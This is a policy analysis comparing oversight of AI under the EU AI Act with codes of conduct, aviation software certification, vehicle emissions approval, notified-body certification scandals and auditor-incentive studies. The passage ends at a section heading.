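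The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In February 2025 the Commission and the board of national regulators recognised the disinformation code as a code of conduct under the DSA, effective 1 July 2025. Independent auditors must now check each year whether a platform keeps its commitments, and the platform must publish the audit report. If a platform refuses to take part without a proper explanation, the Commission can take this into account when deciding whether the platform has broken the law.

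This made the promises easier to check, but some companies then promised less. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checking to its search results or YouTube videos, and that it would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments before the change. Since signatories choose which commitments to accept, a platform can get a clean audit either by keeping its promises or by dropping the difficult ones.

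### The codes against the theory

None of these codes meets all the conditions that Braithwaite, and later Ayres and Braithwaite, set. The table compares them.

| Condition | General-purpose AI code | Data protection codes | Disinformation code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must take part | No | No | No, but an unexplained refusal can count against a platform |
| The law sets a minimum | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in the GDPR | Yes, in general terms |
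| An authority approves the rules | It assessed the code, but does not approve each company's framework | Yes | It recognised the code, but platforms choose their commitments |
| Independent inspectors report to the authority | Mostly not; internal assurance goes to the company's board | Yes, on sanctions | Yes, through yearly audits that the platform pays for |
| Breaking the rules is itself punishable | No | The monitor can exclude a member | No, unless the platform also breaks the DSA |
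| Outsiders see what the authority sees | No, mostly summaries | No | In part, through published reports |

The third condition is harder to meet for AI than it first appears. The Commission judged the general-purpose code adequate, but the code leaves most of the important choices to each company's framework, including how much risk is acceptable. A company must "confirm" its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. The code defines this as getting the approvals required by the applicable governance procedures, which will normally be the company's own. The AI Office can object to a weak framework, but the company does not have to wait for its approval. The company may deliver its full report on the model up to 15 business days after release if it has sent the AI Office an interim report and the Office considers that it is acting in good faith.

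Requiring approval before every release would have drawbacks. It would take many more officials with technical skills, and the experts who led work on the safety chapter already wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. It would also make the Commission partly responsible for whatever the approved model did.

A smaller change would be to add one of Braithwaite's rules to Measure 8.1. The company would have to tell the AI Office within a few days if executives released a model against the written advice of the risk officer or the internal auditor. An inspector could check compliance against the minutes, and an employee who knew of an unreported case could report it through the whistleblower channel that the AI Office opened in November 2025.

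Companies might respond by keeping the advice out of writing, or by choosing risk officers who rarely object. Braithwaite proposed making the compliance director criminally liable for staying silent, which a voluntary code cannot do. But the code could require the risk officer to sign a written recommendation before each release, so that a missing document would be a breach the AI Office could find.

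## Aviation and vehicle approval: codes tied to tests

No EU airline can put a new type of airliner into service until the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has certified the design, and no carmaker can sell a new model in the EU until a national authority has approved it. Industry engineers write much of the technical detail in both sectors, as they do for the AI Act's standards. But a public authority sees the evidence before the product goes on sale and can refuse approval, a power the AI Office does not have over a new AI model. Both sectors are in Section B, so the AI Act's requirements will reach them through these approval systems.

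### How DO-178C makes aircraft software checkable

The main code for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American standards organisation RTCA published in 2011. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C. EASA accepts the code in its guidance, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), as one way to show that software meets the airworthiness rules. A maker may use another method only if EASA approves it and it makes the software equally safe.

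The maker first gives the software a level, based on the worst effect that a malfunction could have on the aircraft. As Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, explain in a NASA study for the American aviation regulator, the level determines which objectives the maker has to meet. Umer (2025), in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, gives the number at each level:

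| Level | Worst effect of a malfunction | Objectives | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Each condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each outcome of a decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Each statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

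Panels on top of an airliner's wings help it brake after landing. A simplified requirement might be that the software extends them only if the pilot has armed the system and the wheels are either carrying weight or spinning. The maker has to trace that requirement to the code and tests, and trace the code and tests back to the requirement. An inspector can pick a requirement and ask for its test, or pick a line of code and ask why it is there.

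Four tests are enough for this decision at level A, although the three conditions have eight combinations:

| Test | Wheels carry weight | Wheels spin | Pilot has armed the system | Panels should extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |

At level B, the first two tests would be enough, because together they produce both outcomes. But the software would pass both even if a programmer had forgotten the condition about spinning wheels. Level A requires tests showing that each condition can change the result by itself, and the third test would catch the mistake.

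*Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024) notes that at levels A and B, someone other than the developer has to check this coverage. That person counts as independent even if they work for the same firm. EASA does the outside check. It receives a set of documents for every project and can ask for any other evidence that the maker met the objectives. Passengers and researchers can't ask for this evidence, so the code makes the software checkable for the regulator but not for the public.

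### Correct software, wrong requirement

According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. That record leaves out accidents in which the software did what its requirements specified.

In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw on a wet runway in a crosswind. One main wheel touched down late and the others slid on the water, so the software did not register the landing and the braking panels extended about nine seconds late. The aircraft overran the runway, and two people died. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Better testing against the requirements would not have prevented these accidents, because the requirements were wrong.

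Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C depends on a separate safety assessment and on correct system requirements. They also found that DO-178C and its supporting documents rarely explain why meeting the objectives is enough for safety. The best argument for DO-178C is therefore its track record.

EASA grounded the 737 MAX within two days of the second crash and let it fly again in January 2021, after Boeing had changed the design. Approval before sale had missed the fault, but because EASA could also withdraw permission to fly, Boeing had to satisfy the agency again.

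### Why learned systems do not fit

DO-178C assumes that people design software from requirements, but a neural network gets its behaviour from training data. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the industry committee on AI in aviation, explains that, as a result, people can't directly understand the model's design or trace its details to the functions it is supposed to perform.

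Engineers can require a camera system to "detect the runway from five kilometres away" during an approach, but none of the millions of learned numbers in its neural network corresponds to that requirement. Code coverage is also of little use, because a typical network does the same multiplications and additions for every image. One photograph can therefore exercise nearly all the code without showing whether the system finds a runway in fog.

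Engineers can estimate how often the system fails by testing it on many examples, but showing that failures are very rare takes an impractical amount of testing. If a system fails with probability p in each hour, the chance of n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the system has to run for about 3/p hours without failing. For large aircraft, a major failure should occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one less than once in a billion. Testing alone would take 300,000 hours for the first target and 3 billion for the second. All the world's airliners fly fewer than 100 million hours a year.

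The hours also have to resemble real use. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that no finite set of tests can prove that a network is right for every possible input. Researchers have therefore tried to prove properties of networks mathematically, and used a tool called Reluplex to verify ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. This works when people can define the dangerous case in numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft. For the runway camera, someone would first have to define mathematically which images show a runway.

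These problems concern software that learns its behaviour, not ordinary code written by an AI tool, which engineers can trace and test like any other code. EASA (2026), in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, suggests that a tool may not need its own approval if people fully and independently verify its output.

### EASA's proposal and the industry's draft

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It presents them as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The rules would cover systems that assist people or work with them, for which EASA wants "learning assurance", evidence about the data and the training process that makes up for the missing link between requirements and code.

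A maker would have to define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the training and test data represent them. For the runway camera, this might mean four kinds of weather, three kinds of light and five runway surfaces, or 60 combinations. An inspector could count the images for each combination and ask why there are only three of a snow-covered runway at dusk. This restores some traceability, because the inspector can trace a requirement to data and a test result, but it does not help with conditions that the maker forgot to list.

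The maker would also have to keep measuring performance in service. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it would at first limit how critical the AI's task may be, and would not allow a certified system to keep learning in operation. A maker could retrain the system on the ground and introduce the new version through a documented change. An inspector would then know that the aircraft is running the tested version.

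The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants regulators to certify AI to the same standards as other aircraft systems, and considers AI unsuitable if nobody can follow its reasoning. If "the same standards" means tracing requirements to code, as DO-178C requires, no neural network could pass. If it means the same level of safety, EASA's limits are a reasonable start, because they keep AI away from tasks where nobody could yet demonstrate that level.

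None of this is binding yet. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, as of September, EASA still had to respond to comments on its proposal. The comment period closed in March. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual parts of aviation. In June, EASA also released a draft that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations without a human present.

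The industry's own standard, ED-324, is late too. SAE International and EUROCAE received about 1,800 comments in a first ballot and planned to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's status page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The August 2025 draft covered only models trained on labelled examples before use, and no software above level C. The committee says it set these limits out of caution about a new technology. The limits also make sense in terms of testing, since 300,000 hours of realistic testing is conceivable but 3 billion is not.

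### The diesel scandal: a test the maker knew

Car approval relies more on measurements of the finished product. A carmaker pays a technical service, a test laboratory designated by a national authority, to test a sample vehicle. If the vehicle passes, the authority approves the type for the whole EU, and the carmaker certifies that each car it builds matches the sample.

The rule on exhaust emissions looked like an ideal verifiable requirement. From 2014, the law allowed new types of diesel car to emit no more than 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides (NOx) per kilometre. It also prescribed the test, in which a technician drove the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds for just under 20 minutes and 11 kilometres. Any competent laboratory could repeat the test and get a similar result.

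But the carmakers knew the procedure too. Volkswagen installed software that monitored the steering wheel, speed, running time and air pressure to detect when the car was in a laboratory. The software ran the emission controls at full effect there and turned them down on the road.

In 2013, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads with portable equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American NOx limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW X5, mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

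The outside measurements, published in May 2014, exposed the problem, but Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a software update. It admitted the cheating only in September 2015, after American regulators had refused to certify its 2016 diesel models for sale without an explanation. The company then said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

European authorities had reason to look beyond the laboratory results, because the Commission's own Joint Research Centre had measured high NOx emissions from diesel cars on the road by 2011. However, national authorities did not look for illegal software, and each had an incentive to be lenient with carmakers that brought it jobs or approval fees.

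Volkswagen's software was only part of the problem. In 2016, the British government tested 37 popular diesel models and found no such software outside the Volkswagen group, but cars approved under the 80-milligram limit still emitted about 500 milligrams on average on the road. Some makers had reduced the emission controls at temperatures below those in the laboratory, and argued that this protected the engine. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a system that worked fully only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius. A car designed to pass a narrow test can be dirty on the road even without software that detects the test.

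### Road tests and checks on cars in use

From September 2017, the EU added a road test to the laboratory test, at first for new types of car. A car carrying portable emissions equipment drives for 90 to 120 minutes in ordinary traffic in towns, on country roads and on motorways. Initially, the car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. Lawmakers later reduced the factor to 1.43, or about 114 milligrams.

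The maker no longer controls the traffic, the weather or the exact route. The test still limits conditions such as temperature and how hard the driver may accelerate, so a maker could in principle detect those limits. But the range of conditions is now so wide that it is much harder to build a car that is clean only during the test.

Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, introduced checks on vehicles after approval. Each member state must check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 it registered in the previous year, and at least five. A country with 2.8 million new vehicles a year must therefore check at least 70. The Commission can also test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a maker up to €30,000 per vehicle, so a carmaker can no longer rely on the goodwill of the authority that approved its car.

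Road measurements since then show that diesel cars approved under the new test emit well under half as much NOx as earlier cars with the same 80-milligram limit. Better exhaust treatment made this possible, but the technology existed before 2017, and many makers did not use it fully until the law required emissions tests on the road.

For carbon dioxide, a car's official figure still comes from the laboratory, but since 2021 new cars have had to record their actual fuel consumption. The first results, which the Commission published in 2024, showed that petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times as much, largely because drivers charged them less often than assumed in the test. The official figure can be wrong even when makers do not cheat, and the gap became visible because the law required data from cars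 in use.

### Automated driving: from one test to a safety case

No single test can establish whether a car drives itself safely, because the possible traffic situations are endless. The UN's forum for vehicle rules, whose regulations the EU applies, therefore combines tests with an assessment of the manufacturer. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while a driver stands ready to take over.

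Some of the regulation's clauses are as testable as those in a toy standard. When the system asks the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop the car. For cars that cut in, guidance in the regulation describes a competent human driver who needs 0.4 seconds to notice the danger and 0.75 seconds to start braking, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 19 metres. The system should avoid any collision that this driver could avoid. On the test track, the technical service chooses the exact speeds and distances, so the maker can't prepare for one known manoeuvre.

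For fully automated vehicles such as driverless shuttles, the Commission adopted its own rules in 2022. Approval under them rests on four kinds of evidence:

- **Safety case:** the maker argues, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe in the conditions for which it designed it.
- **Audit:** the authority examines how the maker finds and manages risks during development and operation.
- **Tests:** the technical service tests the vehicle on a track and on the road.
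- **Reports from use:** the maker reports safety-relevant events after approval.

The UN has been preparing similar rules for automated driving in general. Its working party on automated vehicles agreed on a draft in January 2026, and the forum planned to vote on it in June. A regulation adopted then would come into force in early 2027, so approvals in late 2026 are still based on the older rules.

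Holloway and Graydon cite a common definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use and environment. Unlike a checklist, a safety case requires the maker to state its assumptions, so an assessor can challenge them. For example, an argument that the maker has eliminated every identified hazard depends on the maker having identified all the important ones. But the maker also chooses the argument, and an assessor with less data may struggle to find what is missing.

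Industry standards supply much of the content. ISO 26262 deals with faults in a car's electronics. The maker rates each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still control the car, and the highest ratings bring the strictest development requirements. But an automated car can hit a pedestrian without any fault if its software mistakes the person for a shadow. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the safety work to such errors in AI, including the data used for training and testing. The law does not require makers to follow either standard, but Regulation 157 requires its assessors to be competent in ISO 26262, so a maker that ignores it can expect questions from them.

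The Commission's 2022 rules also suggest a target of no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the formula for aircraft, a maker would need 30 million hours without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would take about five and a half years. Road tests before approval can catch bad systems but can't prove that a system meets the target, so most of the evidence has to come from simulation, the safety case and later use.

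Reports from use matter even more for automated cars than for diesel cars, and outsiders are less able to check them. The West Virginia researchers needed only a car, a road and portable equipment to measure exhaust emissions. To measure how often an automated car causes injuries, they would need the total hours the fleet drove with the system on, and the maker holds that figure. Authorities could publish it for each approved type, along with the number of serious events. Deaths would be too rare for an early comparison with the target, but injuries and collisions would show much sooner whether one system was doing worse than the others.

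## Notified bodies: what outside certification has caught and missed

In the EU, only EASA can certify an aircraft design. For most other products that need an outside check before sale, the maker chooses a company called a notified body to do the check and pays its fee. Notified bodies will also check some AI systems once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply.

### Designation, fees and supervision

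Each member state must have at least one notifying authority, which assesses, designates and monitors notified bodies, according to *Article 28*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the AI Act. Germany plans to use its existing authorities. For example, its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, designates bodies for radio equipment and will do the same for AI in that equipment.

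A certification company applies to the authority, usually with a certificate of competence from the national accreditation body. It must be independent of the providers it assesses, must not advise them, and must have insurance and staff who understand the relevant kind of AI. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object, or two months if the company has no accreditation. After that, the company can work for customers across the EU.

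The provider pays for the assessment. EU product law generally bars notified bodies from tying their assessors' pay to the number or results of their assessments, but a body's income still depends on customers who could choose another body. A provider can't apply to two bodies at once for the same AI system, and the bodies have to tell each other about certificates they refuse.

When a notified body refuses to certify a dangerous product, few people outside the two firms hear of it, whereas a dangerous product with a certificate may end up in court. The known cases therefore show how certification fails but not how often.

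### What a notified body examines

Under the MDR, a notified body audits the maker's quality management system and reads its technical files. For medium-risk devices it may read the files for only a sample of the maker's products, but for the riskiest implants it reads every file. It must audit the maker at least once a year, and at least once every five years it must visit unannounced and test samples. Its certificates last up to five years.

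The AI Act adds to this for AI in Section A products. The notified body can access the training and test data where relevant. If the provider's own tests don't satisfy it, the body must run adequate tests itself. It can demand the trained model only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed. In July 2026 the European Union added an assessment of the AI quality management system to the procedure.

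A notified body could thus run the brain-scan software on its own scans, but it is required to do so only if the maker's tests don't satisfy it, and well-organized documentation may be enough to satisfy it. BSI (2026), a British certifier, also warned that under the faster designation procedure authorities might not check whether a body can run such tests.

### Which AI systems need one

| AI system | Who assesses it before sale |
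|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as sorting CVs or scoring loans | The provider alone |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied cited standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Biometric systems for police, migration or asylum authorities that need an outside assessment | The market surveillance authority, acting as notified body |
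| AI in Section A products, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever assesses the product under the sector law |
| AI in Section B products, such as aircraft and machinery | Whoever the sector law names |

The Commission has cited no standards for Articles 9 to 15, so every provider of a biometric system would need an outside assessment if the rules applied today. Fewer providers should need one as the Commission cites standards.

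In July 2026 the European Union also added 22 codes to the Act that define what each notified body may assess. Eleven cover the product laws in Section A, three cover kinds of biometric system and eight cover kinds of AI technology. The brain-scan software would need a body with codes AIP 0111, for medical devices, and AIH 0204, for systems that process images and video. AI agents fall under AIH 0401, a code for emerging technologies that the other codes do not cover.

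*Article 35* (European Commission) requires the Commission to keep a public list of notified bodies and the activities they may carry out. A hospital will be able to look up whether the body that certified its software was designated for image systems. But the designation codes are broad, and the same pair of codes covers both brain scans and photos of moles. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how the choice of procedure for a system affects the requirements on the bodies that assess it.

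### The 18-month bridge and the missing bodies

The European Union's amending regulation lets bodies that already certify Section A products assess AI systems against Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act before they are designated under it. Their existing designation must have covered the Act's requirements for independence, freedom from conflicts of interest, professional competence, and enough expert staff. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

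According to a recital, this power lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end in January 2028, six months before the rules for Annex I products apply. The article itself sets no end date, so a body that applied on time but was still waiting in August 2028 could argue that it may carry on. A maker who relied on that argument would risk having an invalid certificate.

Probably no body has yet been designated under the AI Act itself. DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced in March that the Dutch accreditation council had accredited it for biometric AI systems, the first such accreditation. Accreditation supports an application for designation but doesn't replace it. After the May 2026 agreement on amendments to the Act, Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that designation procedures could start only in early 2027, because the EU and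 the member states still had to adopt implementing rules. The European Commission had already cited delays in designating assessment bodies when it proposed the amendments.

When the EU's Medical Device Regulation took effect in May 2021, only about 20 notified bodies had been designated under it. There were 51 by December 2025, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), but by then lawmakers had extended the transitional periods to avoid shortages. Late designation could leave providers of biometric systems in a similar queue for certification in 2027.

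### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, sold breast implants to about 300,000 women worldwide, possibly more. In 1997 it hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to assess its quality management system. After the EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class in 2003, TÜV also had to approve the design file. Under the device directive of the time, PIP could then declare that its implants met the law and put the CE marking on them (GMP Review, 2012).

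The design file named a medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel of its own. The founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide this from TÜV. The EU's Court of Justice later noted that TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 but never checked its business records or had the implants inspected.

TÜV argued that its job was to check quality management, not to test products or verify that PIP used the declared materials. A French appeal court agreed in 2015, according to TÜV's account in Clinica (2015). Medical Xpress (2013) had reported complaints from lawyers for victims and distributors that TÜV never used the means it had, such as unannounced visits and sample tests. Courts have since disagreed on whether TÜV should have done more.

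TÜV also maintained that the fraud was "undetectable", according to Medical Xpress (2018). That is hard to accept. For example, a maker that sold 20,000 implants a year with 300 grams of gel in each would need six tonnes of gel. If its invoices showed only one tonne of the approved gel, an auditor could see that something was wrong. A laboratory could also have compared the gel in a finished implant with the gel described in the maker's file.

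The French regulator, then called Afssaps and now ANSM, uncovered the fraud after noticing in 2009 that reports of ruptured implants had been rising. It had also received a warning from a surgeon and a denunciation, according to ANSM's *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company* (2020). PIP's answers were inconsistent, so the regulator inspected the factory from 16 to 18 March 2010 and found the undeclared gel. It took the implants off the market that month. Most implants made since 2001 contained the gel, according to Afssaps' *Silicone filled breast implants manufactured by Poly Implant Prosthese (PIP)* (2010).

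A private auditor's wish to keep its client doesn't fully explain why the fraud at PIP went undetected. TGA's *Quality System Audit Report* records that Australia's public regulator also audited PIP's quality system, from 17 to 19 November 2003, and the fraud went on for another six years. French inspectors found it in three days, but they already had the injury reports and a tip-off, and they looked at what was in the implants.

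### The hip that didn't exist

In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and *The Daily Telegraph* tested the certifiers. They invented a Chinese company and a metal hip joint, and based the joint's design file on a real hip that its maker had recalled because it released metal into patients' bodies. The file included data that should have worried any reader.

A Slovak notified body was willing to approve the design. An employee of another certifier told the reporters that the certifier was on the side of manufacturers, not patients. The reporters had picked bodies they expected to be lenient, so the test doesn't show how a typical one would have behaved. But a maker with a bad product would also pick a lenient body, and a certificate from any of them would have opened the whole EU market.

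A Dutch television journalist later repeated the experiment with a supposed pelvic implant made from mandarin netting, and certifiers again raised no serious objection.

### The joint audits

After the PIP scandal, the Commission stopped leaving each country to supervise its device certifiers alone. From 2013, teams from the Commission and two other member states joined the national authority when it assessed a certifier. They found staff without the right expertise and superficial reviews of clinical data, the evidence on which the imaginary hip should have been rejected. Some certifiers had to stop issuing certificates until they had fixed the problems, and others gave up their designation or certified fewer kinds of device. Within about five years, the number of device certifiers fell from about 80 to fewer than 60.

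The joint visits are some of the best evidence that supervising certifiers can work, because the visitors had no reason to protect a local company. They don't prove that devices became safer. Some of the certifiers that left may have been competent but small, and their customers had to find new ones. The AI Act doesn't require such visits. The Commission can investigate a certifier whose competence it has reason to doubt, but the national authority makes the first decision.

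The joint audits checked the notified bodies. For manufacturers, the main lesson of the PIP scandal was the need for surprise visits. FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* reports that notified bodies had been allowed to make such visits but rarely did. The Commission recommended them in 2013, and the MDR made them compulsory.

The pending reform of the device laws would largely undo this. The Commission's proposal would limit unannounced audits to cases with a specific reason, allow more remote audits and make routine audits less frequent, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). Certificates would generally no longer expire, as the UK government notes in its summary, although periodic reviews would continue.

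MedTech Europe (2026), which represents device makers, argues that certifiers could then focus on makers with a poor record or worrying reports from use. The certifiers, who sell these audits, object. In July 2026 the TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* warned that authorities would often discover defects only after a suspicion arose or someone was hurt. The PIP case supports their argument, because the rise in ruptures became clear only about eight years after the company began using the wrong gel on a large scale, although it held valid certificates throughout.

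A surprise visit every five years would not have been a strong safeguard either. Surprise checks on software are cheaper because nobody has to travel to a factory. A notified body could take the version of the brain-scan program that a hospital is running, test it on scans from its own collection and tell the maker only afterwards.

### Grenfell Tower: good tests, misleading certificates

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. In its final report, published in September 2024, the public inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made the cladding panels and insulation. British organisations outside the notified body system issued the companies' certificates and test reports, but like notified bodies, they earned their money from the firms they checked.

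In two of the three main cases, the tests had given a correct warning:

- **Arconic, cladding panels:** in 2004 the panels burned far worse when folded into "cassettes", the form later used at Grenfell, than when riveted flat. Arconic withheld the result from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private certifier, which in 2008 issued a certificate that did not distinguish between the two forms.
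- **Celotex, insulation:** a wall containing its foam failed a fire test in early 2014. For a second test the company added fire-resistant boards at critical points, and the wall passed. The report from the laboratory, the Building Research Establishment, did not mention the boards, and the inquiry found the laboratory complicit.
- **Kingspan, insulation:** the company had passed a test in 2005 with one particular wall and used it for years to sell its foam for tall buildings in general. The result applied only to that wall, and Kingspan had since changed the foam.

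The inquiry attributed much of the success of Arconic and Kingspan to the BBA's incompetence and its "ingrained willingness to accommodate customers". It also criticised the national accreditation body, which was supposed to supervise the certifiers, for relying too much on their good faith.

An architect reading the certificates could not have discovered this, because they left out the failed tests. The inquiry therefore recommended that certificates include all the test results behind them, and that makers give a regulator each product's complete testing history. Under the same rule, an AI firm that tested its software on 20 samples could not submit only the best result. The AI Act requires providers to describe their testing in their technical documentation, but does not clearly require them to list every failed attempt.

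The inquiry also wanted a public regulator to take over certifying construction products. The British government rejected this part in 2025 because a regulator that issued certificates would have a conflict of interest when it later enforced the rules on those products. The objection is fair, although aviation authorities operate with the same conflict.

### Who pays the auditor: the trial in Gujarat

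These cases suggest that certifiers are lenient towards paying customers, but they are all scandals and may not be typical. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested this with a randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories there with a high potential for pollution had to hire an environmental auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to new rules for two years.

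| | Usual system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, by lot |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund |
| Fee | Negotiated | Fixed |
| Second measurement by another team | No | Yes, for a random sample |
| Bonus for accurate readings | No | Yes, in the second year |

To check the auditors' reports, the researchers also had independent engineers measure emissions at factories in both groups. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied.

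The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a factory from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. Most of this modest reduction came from the dirtiest factories, presumably because they expected the regulator to act on an honest report.

European certifiers have reputations to lose, and the authorities that supervise them are probably harder to fool than those in Gujarat, so there is good reason not to expect an effect of the same size. But the incentive is the same, and it also matters in rich countries. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where car owners choose the garage that tests their car. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers they failed. This study was not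 an experiment, but its results are consistent with the fake hip case.

A more serious limit is that the Gujarat trial introduced the lottery, the central fund, the second measurements and the bonus together, so nobody can tell which had the most effect. The second measurements were also possible only because soot can be measured. Under the AI Act, they would work only where a standard contains a measurable requirement.

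Assigning notified bodies by lot would be difficult at first. If only three bodies in the EU can assess AI in medical images, a lottery among them would change little, and a wider one may give a maker an assessor who doesn't know its product. Money is also a problem, because the device reform would cut the bodies' fees by at least half for the smallest firms and at least a quarter for small ones. Technology Industries of Finland's *Extensive Proposal to Amend Medical Device Regulations* notes that most of the bodies' customers are small or medium-sized, and warns that only a few large certifiers might survive.

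An authority can re-test certified devices without setting up a lottery or a fund. Suppose a notified body has certified 40 AI devices, and four of them fall below the pass mark in their standard. If the authority re-tests five devices at random each year, it has a 43% chance of picking at least one of the four in the first year, and an 89% chance over four years. The notified body would know these odds when deciding how closely to review the next file.

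## Certified management systems and actual safety performance

EN 18286, the quality management standard for the AI Act, contains no pass mark that an authority could re-test a product against. An auditor who finds a provider's quality management system in order therefore has to assume that it leads to safer AI. Researchers have tested whether management systems improve safety in factories, where certified ones have been common for decades.

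### Regulating how a firm manages risk

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three ways to regulate a risk. A regulator can require a meat plant to follow a step, such as cooking at a certain temperature, or to achieve a result, such as staying under a maximum bacteria count in the finished product. Or it can require the plant to work out where germs could get in, set its own controls there, monitor them and keep records. This third approach is management-based regulation, which many American food safety rules use.

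Regulators can effectively prescribe steps when plants are alike, or results when inspectors can measure them cheaply. Management-based regulation is meant for cases where neither condition holds. The firm knows its own process better than any inspector does, so the regulator requires it to use that knowledge.

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI is such a case because the products differ widely, change quickly and can do harm in ways that are hard to list in advance. They see the AI Act's duty of "continuous iterative" risk management (Article 9) as an example of this approach. Article 17 extends the approach to the whole firm.

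One of Coglianese and Crum's cases is the self-driving test car that killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona in 2018. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not identify her correctly or predict whether their paths would cross. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's safety plan might have led to more testing at night. That would have depended on the reviewer thinking of it. They also accept that a fixed performance test can suit AI with a narrow task, such as assisted braking. By that reasoning, makers of brain-scan software could be required to pass such a test as well as run a management system.

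Regulators tend to choose management-based rules where results are hard to measure, which also makes it hard to tell whether the rules worked. The most useful studies come from fields where someone already recorded harms, such as workplace injuries and toxic releases.

### Better firms, or firms made better?

Certified firms may outperform others because good firms are more likely to seek a certificate, or because the work of getting and keeping one improves the firm. Either effect helps a customer choose a supplier, but lawmakers who make the system compulsory gain only from the second, since the first doesn't change how any firm performs.

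Suppose these are the yearly injuries per 100 workers in three groups of factories (the figures are invented):

| Factories | Before certification | After certification |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Similar, but never certified | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| All others | 7.0 | 6.3 |

Compared with the similar factories, which started from the same injury level and ended at 4.5, certification reduced injuries by 20%. This is the fairest comparison. The certified factories ended with 43% fewer injuries than "all others", but they were safer to begin with. Their own injuries fell by 28% after certification, but injuries fell by 10% everywhere.

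To find similar factories, researchers often estimate how likely each factory was to seek a certificate, given its size, industry and injury record. They then match each certified factory with an uncertified one that had the same likelihood. Comparing changes in the two groups' safety performance, rather than final levels, removes differences between the groups that stay constant over time.

This method can still mislead. If a factory hires a new safety manager who buys machine guards and also applies for the certificate, the researchers will credit the certificate with the effect of the guards. They can check whether the two groups followed similar trends in earlier years, but not whether something else changed when a factory was certified.

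### What happened after certification

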